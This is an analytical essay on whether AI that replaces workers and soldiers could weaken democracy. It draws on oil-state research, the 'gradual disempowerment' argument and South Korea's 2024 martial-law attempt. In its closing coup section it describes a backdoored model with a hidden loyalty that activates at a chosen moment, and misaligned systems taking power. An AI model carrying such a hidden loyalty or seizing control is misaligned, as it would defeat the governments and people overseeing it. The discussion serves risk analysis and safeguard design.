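Roughly nine in ten of Qatar's residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. The minimum wage, introduced in 2021, is 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus food and housing or an allowance for them. Foreign labourers who strike risk deportation, and employers can easily replace them with workers from abroad.

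Qatar complicates the idea that people have power because the economy needs them. The country could not function without its migrant workers, who receive little, but it would suffer much less if its citizens, who receive a great deal, stopped working. The monarchy has reasons to keep its citizens content, since they are few, belong to families the rulers know, and could cause trouble. Their treatment resembles the charity that Wiblin thought a ruler might extend to everyone.

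Qatar's citizens have high incomes and are safe, but they have little say over their own future. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that the discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants who had traditionally influenced them.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

The Gulf states might have stayed monarchies even without oil, so a few examples are not enough to show whether oil money itself strengthens autocrats. Ross tried to separate the effect of oil from other causes, such as religion and region, by comparing 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He concluded that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less democratic.

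Ross tested several explanations for how oil could hinder democracy. A government with enough oil revenue can avoid taxing people, which gives them less reason to demand a say. It can also buy support with jobs and favours, and spend more on police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that usually help democracy. The tax explanation has critics. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for their spending.

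In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected to comparing countries with one another. Countries differ in lasting ways that no dataset records, and a country may rely on oil because bad government kept other industries from growing. They instead compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. As resource income rose, democracy tended to weaken in only eight of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. It tended to strengthen in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

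Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that if oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s while countries without oil became far more so, oil may have held the oil states back. Tracking only the oil states would miss this. Haber and Menaldo had also compared oil states with their neighbours, but when Andersen and Ross reworked that test, they mostly found the same pattern as in their other results.

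Andersen and Ross's larger objection was that most of the two centuries in the data contain almost no oil wealth to study. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until about 1970, a few Western companies also kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

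If oil money helps autocrats, the effect should appear once they have the money. Andersen and Ross therefore compared how often countries became democratic before and after 1980:

| Yearly chance of becoming a democracy | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil income above $100 a person | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| All other countries | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Oil income above $500 a person | 1.90% | 0.74% |
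| All other countries | 1.66% | 3.51% |

Before 1980, oil made no visible difference to how often countries became democracies. Afterwards, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil-rich countries, and at almost five times the rate of the major producers. A country has a 56 percent chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years at the yearly rate for countries without much oil (3.70 percent), compared with 29 percent at the rate for oil-rich countries (1.56 percent).

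These rates do not account for other differences between the countries, so Andersen and Ross also reran Haber and Menaldo's main statistical model, which uses a democracy score from 0 to 100 and controls for income, civil war, and lasting differences between countries. In the original model, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person was associated with the score rising by 0.055 points more a year. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to differ after 1980, it was negative for the later years. The change was statistically significant, but the negative effect was distinguishable from zero only when they placed the break in 1982 or later.

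The size of the effect also depends heavily on the date of the break. In another version of the model, a large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers the democracy score over five years by 1 point if the break comes in 1980 and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Among oil producers after 1984, oil explains about 3 percent of the changes in democracy within countries, which is small but still notable because few things predict these changes well.

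O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, later used further measures of democracy and several statistical methods, and found no robust long-run effect of oil rents. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things, since oil could help a dictator avoid a transition to democracy without much changing the average country's democracy score. Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument about which period to study, because a theory about governments with oil money should be tested on governments that have it. But the claim that oil makes autocracy inevitable has little support.

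Andersen and Ross mention the finding most useful to Shulman in a footnote. They report that in other studies, oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies, which supports his distinction between democracies and dictatorships. But averages hide cases such as Venezuela, which elected its governments from 1958 and lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, who used oil money to pay for much of what they did.

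The history of nationalisation also raises a problem for public ownership of AI. Andersen and Ross note research suggesting that oil does political harm only when the government dominates the industry. A public AI fund would give voters a claim on the profits, but it would also give whoever governs an income that does not depend on taxpayers. Norway kept the voters' claim separate from the government's income by investing its fund abroad under rules that parliament sets. A government that owned its country's AI companies and funded itself from their profits would be closer to the position of the oil autocrats after 1974.

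### Where the comparison breaks down

Even the richest oil states have needed workers and soldiers, who have sometimes turned against their rulers. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut Iran's production to a fraction of its usual level and helped bring down the Shah. In Libya in 2011, soldiers in Benghazi changed sides, although Muammar Gaddafi had controlled the country's oil for four decades. AI that reliably obeyed the ruler could replace both groups, producing the income and policing the population.

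Even oil workers had limited leverage. When much of Venezuela's state oil company went on strike in the winter of 2002 to 2003, output collapsed, but Chávez stayed in power and fired around 18,000 employees. He still had to find others who could run the wells, which a government with obedient AI would not have to do.

Oil states also depend on foreign buyers, who can refuse to pay. An AI economy might at first depend even more on customers, because AI revenue comes from the people and firms that buy the service. But people can spend only what they receive in wages or transfers, so being customers gives them little independent power once wages disappear. A mature machine economy could keep producing for its owners or the state without selling much to anyone else.

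AI could also bring in far more money than oil has. A ruler with AI could afford to treat a whole population as generously as Qatar treats its citizens, so fewer people might end up as poor as most Equatorial Guineans. But the same wealth would make control of the state more valuable. Oil wealth has mostly gone to small or medium-sized countries with stronger neighbors. Alaska had to obey the US Supreme Court, but no outside court could overrule the government of a country that led the world in AI.

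The Norwegian state has received a very large income from oil while continuing to need its citizens. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, taxes on ordinary people and businesses still pay for most of the budget, and the army still conscripts young men and women. Norway's success is good evidence that a working democracy can share a windfall, but its voters have never faced the situation that worries Shulman's critics, in which they would have to defend their share against a government that could do without them.

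## The gradual disempowerment argument: states that no longer need citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if a state no longer needed people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, they could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. This could happen without a coup and even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Their conclusion conflicts with Carl Shulman's expectation that voters would get a share of the benefits.

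### Why institutions serve people at all

People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they cannot run without them. A car factory has to pay its workers enough to keep them, and a government has to keep its soldiers and tax collectors willing to do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than voting does. They think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

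Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and wages have made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century. Americans therefore mostly produce things for one another. If AI systems did most of the work, most people would no longer earn money to spend, and businesses would do better by serving those who had money, such as a few owners or other automated businesses.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land and energy because automated businesses outbid them.

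Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have always spread through people, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, choose and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea can spread without healthy followers. They illustrate relative disempowerment with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, although their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

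People can hand a task to a machine without being disempowered. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a town that lets AI time its traffic lights loses nothing important if residents can still change the timing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a rich population with formal voting rights could be disempowered, but only if it could no longer use those rights to take decisions back.

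### From wages to votes

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from households and $20 billion from thousands of ordinary companies. AI then takes over most work. Wages fall, so households pay only $30 billion. Ordinary companies still pay $20 billion, but five AI companies pay $250 billion, so the government collects three times as much as before.

If a tenth of households stopped working, the government would lose 1 percent of its revenue, down from 8 percent before the change. If one of the five AI companies moved abroad, the government would lose about 17 percent. A finance minister would therefore have good reason to ask those companies what they want. Spending on power stations for data centres would also bring in far more revenue than spending on schools, which used to produce future taxpayers.

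The argument so far is plausible, but it lacks a reason why voters' demands would lose force. Ministers need votes to stay in office no matter who pays the taxes. The AI companies could fund campaigns and threaten to leave, but voters could still elect a party that taxed the companies heavily. For the argument to hold, something else has to weaken elections or prevent the winners from doing what they promised.

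David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, suggested how this could happen when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in August 2025. He expects every politician to promise to protect people from automation and then find that no workable policy does so, because a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Voters would replace one disappointing party with another that faced the same pressure.

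Duvenaud also expects trouble from people who have no work and depend on a basic income. They would have time to protest and a strong reason to, since lobbying would be their only way to get more money. He thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of the population could block roads all day, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. Wiblin, his interviewer, saw a tension in this, because the same people seemed to be both losing power and becoming more troublesome. Duvenaud replied that governments would crack down because the protesters were so effective.

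The crackdown does not follow from the change in revenue alone. A government facing millions of angry voters can also give them what they want, and in a democracy it has an electoral reason to do so. To repress them, it needs police and soldiers who will obey. Automated forces might obey, but then the danger comes from control of those forces as much as from the new tax base.

Kulveit and colleagues object more directly to Shulman's proposal. If the state taxes the machine economy and pays everyone an income, it solves the problem of wages by making people depend on the state, which they call shifting the burden. An employee who criticises the government can usually still live on a private salary, but someone whose whole income comes from a public dividend has more to fear from speaking out. As in the oil states, the government would pay the people instead of being funded by them.

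A constitution could make such a dividend automatic and equal, so that officials could not withhold it from their critics. Alaska's experience suggests that an ordinary law would be too weak. But even a constitutional dividend would work only if the government obeyed the courts.

Other remedies can also move the problem from one part of society to another. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they may read. If voters get more direct control over the state, anyone who can shape their opinions gains more from doing so. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the economy, the state and culture will keep one another in check. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more of them.

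### Whether states grant rights because they need people

In the interview, Duvenaud summed up the historical premise as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western governments have treated people well for two or three centuries because free and educated citizens made countries richer and stronger. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because rulers needed taxes and soldiers. However, some of the best-known research puts more weight on people's ability to make trouble.

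In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the rich gave poor people the vote to prevent revolution. Poor people can organise a revolt only occasionally, for instance after a bad harvest or a lost war. The rich could promise them money, but would have no reason to keep paying once the threat had passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then set taxes themselves in later years.

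Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this account. It followed widespread riots and enlarged the electorate from roughly 500,000 men to 800,000. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the farm labourers' riots of 1830 and 1831 within ten kilometres of each English constituency. They found that voters who had seen riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of reform.

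This theory partly supports Shulman's view, since people do not need jobs to riot, and the vote is supposed to outlast the threat that produced it. But Acemoglu and Robinson also argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that the rich support a coup when they would lose less by ending democracy than by paying the taxes it imposes. Obedient machines could reduce those losses, and the enormous payouts that Shulman expects voters to demand would give owners more to gain from a coup. On this view, a modest tax would be safer for democracy, and after a hundredfold rise in output it would be enough to end poverty.

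In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found a different link between soldiers and redistribution. They studied twenty countries over two centuries. Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top income tax rates far more than countries that did not. The top rate in the United States went from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. They think people came to believe that if the state was conscripting young men, it was only fair to tax the rich more.

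They found little sign that universal suffrage by itself led countries to tax the rich heavily. They also expect the wartime argument to be harder to make now that missiles and drones have replaced mass armies. Both points weaken Shulman's prediction that democracies would share more than they do today. Both points matter less for his claim that present levels of redistribution would be enough, because that claim does not depend on high tax rates.

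Being needed has often failed to protect people. Before the American Civil War, cotton was the largest export of the United States, and it depended on enslaved workers who had no rights. Around 1900, Southern states took away most Black men's votes even though they still needed Black farm workers. Qatar also needs its migrant workers but restricts their rights, though less severely. Workers gain from being needed only if they can refuse to work without being forced back.

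States also treat some people well without needing them much. In 1908 Britain introduced pensions for poor people over 70, who had paid no contributions and were too old to be needed in factories or the army. Pensions are now the largest part of social spending in most rich countries. In 2005 George W. Bush failed to move part of Social Security, the US public pension system, into private accounts, even though he had just won re-election and his party controlled Congress.

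The US federal government spends several times as much on each older person as on each child, although children are the future workers and soldiers. State and local governments make up some of the difference by paying for schools. The federal gap is still hard to explain if a state's needs determine whom it looks after. Voting may explain it better, since older people vote and children cannot.

Pensioners are an imperfect test. They used to work, many have working children who would otherwise support them, and every worker expects to become a pensioner. In a fully automated economy, there would be no working majority to take their side. But nearly all voters would live on public payments, so they would share a strong interest in protecting those payments.

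Electoral competition can also extend rights without a threat from the people who receive them. Adam Przeworski compared extensions of the vote around the world in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) and concluded that poorer men generally had to fight for it, while parties supported votes for women largely when they expected to benefit. India gave the vote to every adult in 1950, when most of its people were poor farmers who could not read and paid no income tax. Indira Gandhi suspended many civil liberties in 1975, but she held an election two years later, lost, and left office.

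The historical evidence therefore supports only part of Duvenaud's premise. Rulers often gave up power because people could riot, strike or refuse to fight. Once people had the vote, parties competed for their votes and protected groups that had little else to bargain with, such as Britain's pensioners and India's farmers. But the governments that protected these groups still relied on human police, soldiers and officials, so history has no example of an electorate that kept its power when the state could do without nearly everyone.

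### How obedient machines can drift together

Even if governments remained willing to serve voters, competition could push people to hand decisions over to AI. Suppose two freight companies own obedient AI systems that plan their routes. Managers at both firms check every plan, which takes a day. One firm drops the check, answers customers within a minute and wins most of the business, so the other drops it too. Later the systems start proposing investments, and directors approve them because a proper review would take longer than their rivals take to act. Both owners would have preferred to keep control, but either would have lost business by doing so alone.

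The owners might ask their systems whether this was wise, and the systems might honestly reply that it was bad for both firms but that stopping alone would be worse. Even if solving alignment made each system faithful to its owner, the owners would still need to agree with each other to stop.

Duvenaud pointed to short online videos as a present-day example. Viewers regret the time they spend on them, and many of their makers would rather make something better, but better videos get fewer views. Giving every video maker an obedient AI assistant would not change that. He expects similar pressure in medicine, where a hospital that let a human operate would look reckless once machines were safer. Patients would benefit from that change, and handing over decisions is often reasonable when each is considered separately.

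People may lose influence before machines can do whole jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even if their work reflects human values less well. Important work would then gradually reflect less of what people care about, even while people still did some of it.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, generalises the point by arguing that alignment does not carry over from a system's parts to the whole. In one experiment he cites, researchers built organisations from several AI agents that all followed the same ethical principles. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. In another study he cites, a program sent more police to districts with more recorded crime. The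 extra police recorded more crime there, so the program sent even more police, even though the police recorded crime accurately wherever they went.

Großmann admits that none of the studies of agent groups first established that each agent was perfectly aligned. The studies show that agents that behave well individually can still behave badly as a group, which is a much weaker claim than that humanity will lose control. Fishing fleets can also empty a sea even when every crew follows its owner's instructions, and governments have sometimes prevented this with quotas.

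### Großmann's challenge to the assumption itself

Großmann also denies that anyone could solve alignment. He thinks the goal is poorly defined, because people's values conflict and change, and AI systems may help change them. If researchers call a system misaligned whenever its actions eventually do harm, the label doesn't explain why the harm happened. He imagines an AI in 2000 that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Everyone might have called it aligned at the time, then changed their minds decades later if transformers had caused a disaster.

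The narrower definition avoids part of the problem because it requires only that a system do what its operator intends. But operators can also be unclear about what they intend. A health ministry that wants shorter waits may not have decided how much inconvenience patients should accept in return, and its officials may disagree.

Großmann argues that even with a clear target, nobody can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. He relies on computer science results showing that for some broad classes of programs, no procedure can always determine whether a program has a given property. These results concern the worst case, and he accepts that engineers can give guarantees for narrow tasks under restricted conditions. Rare failures also add up. If AI systems took a billion actions a day and one in a million went wrong, a thousand would fail every day.

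If Großmann is right, engineers can get closer to solving alignment but can never certify that they have solved it. The political question would remain, because systems that nearly always obey could still replace workers and soldiers. He wants governments and companies to prepare institutions now rather than wait for a technical solution, and to keep the people who deploy AI agents identifiable and accountable.

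Zvi Mowshowitz expressed a similar view of what alignment can achieve in an August 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. The host had told him that David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, had lowered his estimate of the chance of doom from around 70 percent to under 5 percent because training AI systems on written principles seemed to be working. Mowshowitz answered that solving alignment was only "the price of admission".

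He explained that a 95 percent chance of solving alignment means at least a 5 percent chance of doom, since aligned systems could also lead to disaster. For example, if all unaligned futures and a third of aligned ones go badly, the chance of a bad outcome is about 37 percent. The one-third figure is an illustration, not his estimate.

Mowshowitz's 2024 review of Shulman had mostly asked questions, but he now described a dilemma. One dominant authority could reserve some decisions for humans without worrying about faster rivals, but then a small group would hold enormous power. If many groups competed, nobody would make the overall decision, and the groups would hand over more and more to AI. He said he had no good answer and wanted developers to slow down.

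Some arrangements fall between these extremes. Airlines compete, but all must follow safety rules that none of them controls. Similar rules for AI would have to cover countries as well as companies, and someone would have to enforce them.

### Warnings, ownership and law

Obedient AI could also help people resist disempowerment. If the systems are honest and good at forecasting, they can warn voters that a policy will cost them their influence and suggest how to prevent it. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope, but said it might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as he thinks they did before the First World War. Governments may also keep the most capable systems for themselves and give citizens versions that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

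Warnings sometimes lead governments to act. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them in a treaty that every country eventually joined. The restrictions were easier to accept because companies could develop affordable substitutes, whereas a country that gave up AI labour might lose much of its growth. But solved interpretability would make some agreements easier, because rivals could inspect one another's systems if they agreed to allow it.

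Human ownership of AI is another defence against disempowerment. If alignment were solved, AI systems would not keep profits for themselves, so the money would go to their human owners unless those owners chose otherwise or the law required otherwise. This weakens the parts of *Gradual Disempowerment* in which AI systems accumulate wealth of their own. Duvenaud conceded that he had no decisive story about how humans would permanently lose even a small share.

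He still thinks ownership is fragile. The English aristocracy held the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet it largely missed out on the new industrial wealth. Ordinary people could miss out in the same way, and he noted that most of them could not buy shares in private AI companies such as Anthropic. But an aristocrat who had owned a small part of every new factory would have done much better, so the example is a good argument for giving everyone a broad stake early, as the public wealth funds would.

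Owners also need a government that respects their property. Duvenaud expects this to become harder if land and energy grow scarce, since a family's garden might then support an enormous amount of computing. He compared the pressure on owners to property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses larger than they need. Voters could exempt homes from such a tax, so his example again depends on voters having lost control of the government.

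Legislators could forbid many of the changes that disempower people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. But they expect such laws to serve mainly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may outcompete those that have it.

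How far a less cautious country gets ahead depends on the speed of growth. If two countries start with equal economies and one grows by 20 percent a year while the more cautious one grows by 15 percent, the first is about one and a half times as large after a decade. At 100 percent and 50 percent, it is nearly eighteen times as large. A cautious country would therefore fall much further behind in the explosive economy that Shulman describes.

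A country with a smaller economy does not automatically lose its independence. The US economy is more than ten times the size of Canada's, and Canadians still choose their own government and run their own health system, though they depend partly on American restraint. A cautious country would be in danger if its faster-growing neighbour used its wealth to threaten it, so international agreement matters more than a perfect domestic law.

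Duvenaud says people have considerable influence now but coordinate badly across borders. He thinks AI may make coordination easier, but by then people would have less influence over what is agreed. His co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on an index of how much influence people are losing. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

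### How likely the drift is

Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, meaning a world in which almost everything he values is gone, even if some people survive. The figure is not an estimate of what would happen if alignment were solved, because it also includes failures of alignment and sudden takeovers. He considers it most likely that people will lose some influence gradually, and then machines will escape control or someone will seize power quickly. The figure also depends on his values. He said it would be only 5 or 10 percent if he thought a future of flourishing competition among other beings was good.

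Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay more involved. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly through existing institutions and that much human work will shift to supervising it. Their argument depends partly on doubts about how quickly AI will become able to replace people, so it is less reassuring if, as Shulman assumes, machines can do every job.

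Without relying on such limits, Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would notice what was happening, form movements and fight over it, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrived. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

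The criticism is fair to the version of the story in which people lose everything without much resistance. It is less fair to Duvenaud, who expects mass protest and thinks governments will suppress it. Jedlička expects major conflict and sudden changes of direction, and he does not claim that resistance would succeed. His argument is a reason to think a quiet decline is less likely. The outcome of a fight would depend heavily on when it took place, because a general strike can stop a country while most people still have jobs that matter but would have little effect once machines could do the work without them.

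## South Korea's martial law of 2024 and the prospect of automated soldiers and police

Gradual disempowerment would take years, but a leader who commands the army can try to end democratic government in one night. Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, tried on December 3, 2024. Political scientists call this a self-coup because the person seizing power already holds office lawfully. The attempt collapsed within six hours, partly because soldiers, police and officials did less than Yoon ordered. If alignment were solved, an automated army with Yoon as its operator would have carried out all of his orders.

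### The night of December 3

The opposition controlled the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, and was using its majority to impeach Yoon's officials and cut his budget. In March 2024 Yoon reportedly told his security chiefs over dinner that he meant to declare martial law, and his defence minister objected. In September Yoon moved the minister to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, whom he had known since high school. At Kim's confirmation hearing, opposition members asked whether he would recommend martial law. He called such talk out of date and asked whether they thought the military would even follow the order.

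On the evening of December 3, Yoon told his ministers at a five-minute meeting that he would declare martial law. Most of them opposed him. He declared it on television at 10:27 p.m. without the countersignatures that the constitution requires from the prime minister and the ministers concerned. The decree that followed banned activity by the Assembly and political parties and restricted the press.

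Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members can end martial law, so to keep it in force Yoon had to ensure that fewer than 151 could vote. The army sent around 1,580 troops and 12 helicopters into the operation, and the police closed the Assembly's gates. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), Yoon phoned the national police chief six times. Some members got in by climbing over the walls, but others never reached the chamber.

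Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building at 12:36 a.m. The Asia Business Daily's *Chief Park Taejin Stands Against Martial Law Troops at the National Assembly* describes how opposition aides piled up desks and chairs to gain time until enough members arrived. The session opened at 12:48. Two minutes later, Yoon and Kim ordered commanders to clear the chamber. According to the court, Yoon said to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside".

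At 1:02 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to lift martial law. The soldiers began to leave nine minutes later, and Yoon agreed to lift it shortly before 4:30. The order to clear the chamber had come only 12 minutes before the vote. If the soldiers had removed 40 of the 190 members, the motion would have fallen one vote short.

### Impeachment and trials

The Assembly needed 200 votes to impeach Yoon. Its first attempt failed on December 7 because most of his party stayed away, but a week later 204 members voted to impeach him, which suspended him from office. The Constitutional Court voted 8–0 to remove him on April 4, 2025. Staff at the presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes after the ruling, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon*. Lee Jae Myung, an opposition leader whom Yoon had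 wanted to arrest, won the election that followed.

On January 3, 2025, about 200 guards and soldiers blocked investigators from arresting Yoon at his residence, although a judge had issued a warrant. When the investigators returned on January 15, most of the guards stood aside. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon, partly for using the guards to resist arrest, as the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reported. He had also falsified the official proclamation of martial law and later destroyed it.

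The most serious charge was insurrection. In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison and Kim to 30 years (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). The judge concluded that Yoon meant to paralyse the Assembly for a significant time. Yoon says he was only warning the opposition (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The appeal court will rule on January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

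In another case, judges found that Yoon had sent drones over North Korea in October 2024 to provoke a response that would justify martial law. In December 2026, an appeal court cut his sentence for this from 30 years to 23, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. He denies that the drone flights had any link to martial law and plans a further appeal.

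Several ministers went to prison too. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reported that judges reduced the former justice minister's sentence but upheld his conviction for taking part in the insurrection. They reasoned that a man with his legal career must have known the decree was unconstitutional. So someone who knows an order is illegal and could refuse it may still go along with it.

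### Where the plan needed people

Yoon depended on other people at nearly every step, both on the night and when he later tried to avoid arrest.

| What Yoon needed | Who had to provide it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cover for the declaration | Prime minister and cabinet | Mostly objected and did not countersign; Yoon went ahead |
| Flights over central Seoul | A colonel in charge of the airspace | Held up the helicopters because nobody would tell him their purpose |
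| A sealed parliament | Police | Closed the gates, but many members got in |
| An empty chamber | Soldiers and their commanders | Entered the building but never cleared the chamber |
| Arrests of leading politicians | The deputy head of the intelligence service | Refused to help, and Yoon dismissed him |
| The election commission's computers | Military intelligence troops | Some got in; others dawdled at motorway rest stops |
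| Protection from arrest in January | Presidential guards | Blocked investigators once, then mostly stood aside |

The Constitutional Court concluded that the Assembly could vote quickly only because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Few of them openly mutinied, but people who doubt an order can carry it out slowly or badly without refusing it. One group of soldiers sent to the election commission stopped to eat noodles at a convenience store. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

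If Yoon had commanded automated forces, the airspace system would have cleared the helicopters at once, and drones would have watched the entire wall. Robots could have reached the chamber before the session opened and carried the members out. The crowd and the furniture delayed soldiers who did not want to hurt anyone, but they would hardly have delayed machines ordered to clear the way. The constitution would still have allowed the Assembly to end martial law, and members might have voted by telephone from hiding. But the result had to be carried out, and the machines would have followed Yoon's orders.

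If Yoon could have planned martial law with AI, he would also have needed to persuade fewer accomplices, and there would have been fewer people who could leak the plan. Opposition politicians warned in September 2024 that he was preparing martial law, and one of them said he had information to support this.

Human refusal is an unreliable defence, however. In May 1980 South Korean paratroopers obeyed a military regime and killed well over a hundred people in Gwangju. In Moscow in August 1991, by contrast, commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. The soldiers in Seoul in 2024 had grown up in a democracy and knew what had happened in Gwangju, which probably made them more reluctant to obey.

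Automated soldiers that obeyed only the lawful chain of command would prevent some military coups. Chun Doo-hwan took control of South Korea's army in December 1979 by acting against his superiors, which he could not have done with such forces. But the same obedience would leave generals unable to stop an elected president who tried to seize power unlawfully.

Automation also makes refusal all-or-nothing. If a plot needs 20 people, each of whom independently has a 90 percent chance of obeying, all of them will obey only about 12 percent of the time. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but they do differ. Copies of one AI system will generally make the same choice, so either all of them refuse or none do, depending on whether the system's designers have built in a limit that works.

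### Three routes to a coup with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. A short version with the same title, also published by Forethought, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

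The simplest route is for a leader to replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The leader could do this openly. Each replacement may be legal, and also popular because it saves money and keeps soldiers out of danger. Voters might notice the threat only when nobody was left to refuse an order. Yoon took months to get a cooperative defence minister and never got a fully cooperative army, but a president with such AI systems would have both from the start.

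A plotter can also give AI systems a hidden loyalty. For example, an executive at an AI company might have a model trained to behave normally until a chosen moment and then serve the executive. The army might buy the model, find nothing wrong in testing, and put it in charge of its drones. The elected government would then be the victim, because it would believe it controlled drones that would obey the executive when the moment came.

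The remaining route does not require control of the army at first. Senior people in a company or government keep the strongest AI systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they have enough power to stage a coup. Their rivals have only weaker systems or human advisers.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a different safeguard for each route. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, and companies should audit systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. That would limit the damage one dishonest supplier could do, but it would not restrain a president who commanded the machines from every supplier.

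A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *AI-enabled coups*, raised the further risk that misaligned systems might take power for themselves, because someone who attempts such a coup must trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it. Solving alignment would remove that risk.

### Limits that a president cannot remove

In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that coups are rare in democracies because rival factions expect to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. The losers of an election can count on decent treatment and another chance. Breaking the rules is also risky because soldiers may refuse to join a coup. Shulman thinks AI could suddenly replace those soldiers, so the machines would have to refuse to join a coup too. He admitted that this did not seem "like a super easy problem".

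Keeping AI out of the security forces would avoid this problem, and Shulman sees the case for doing so. But he expects a world with thousands or millions of robots for every person, in which a country without AI in its forces would be close to disarmed. Human officers could still guard a country's parliament, but they could not hold the building against an automated army.

Shulman wants security systems to reject illegal orders, as the law already requires of soldiers. They should also resist illegal reprogramming, since otherwise a plotter could remove the refusal before giving the order. Shulman wants changes to such limits to require a supermajority. In South Korea in 2024, a two-thirds rule would have protected limits already in force, because Yoon's party held 108 of the 300 seats and would have needed 92 votes from other parties to change them. But the opposition, with 192 seats, would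 have been eight votes short of introducing limits against his party's wishes.

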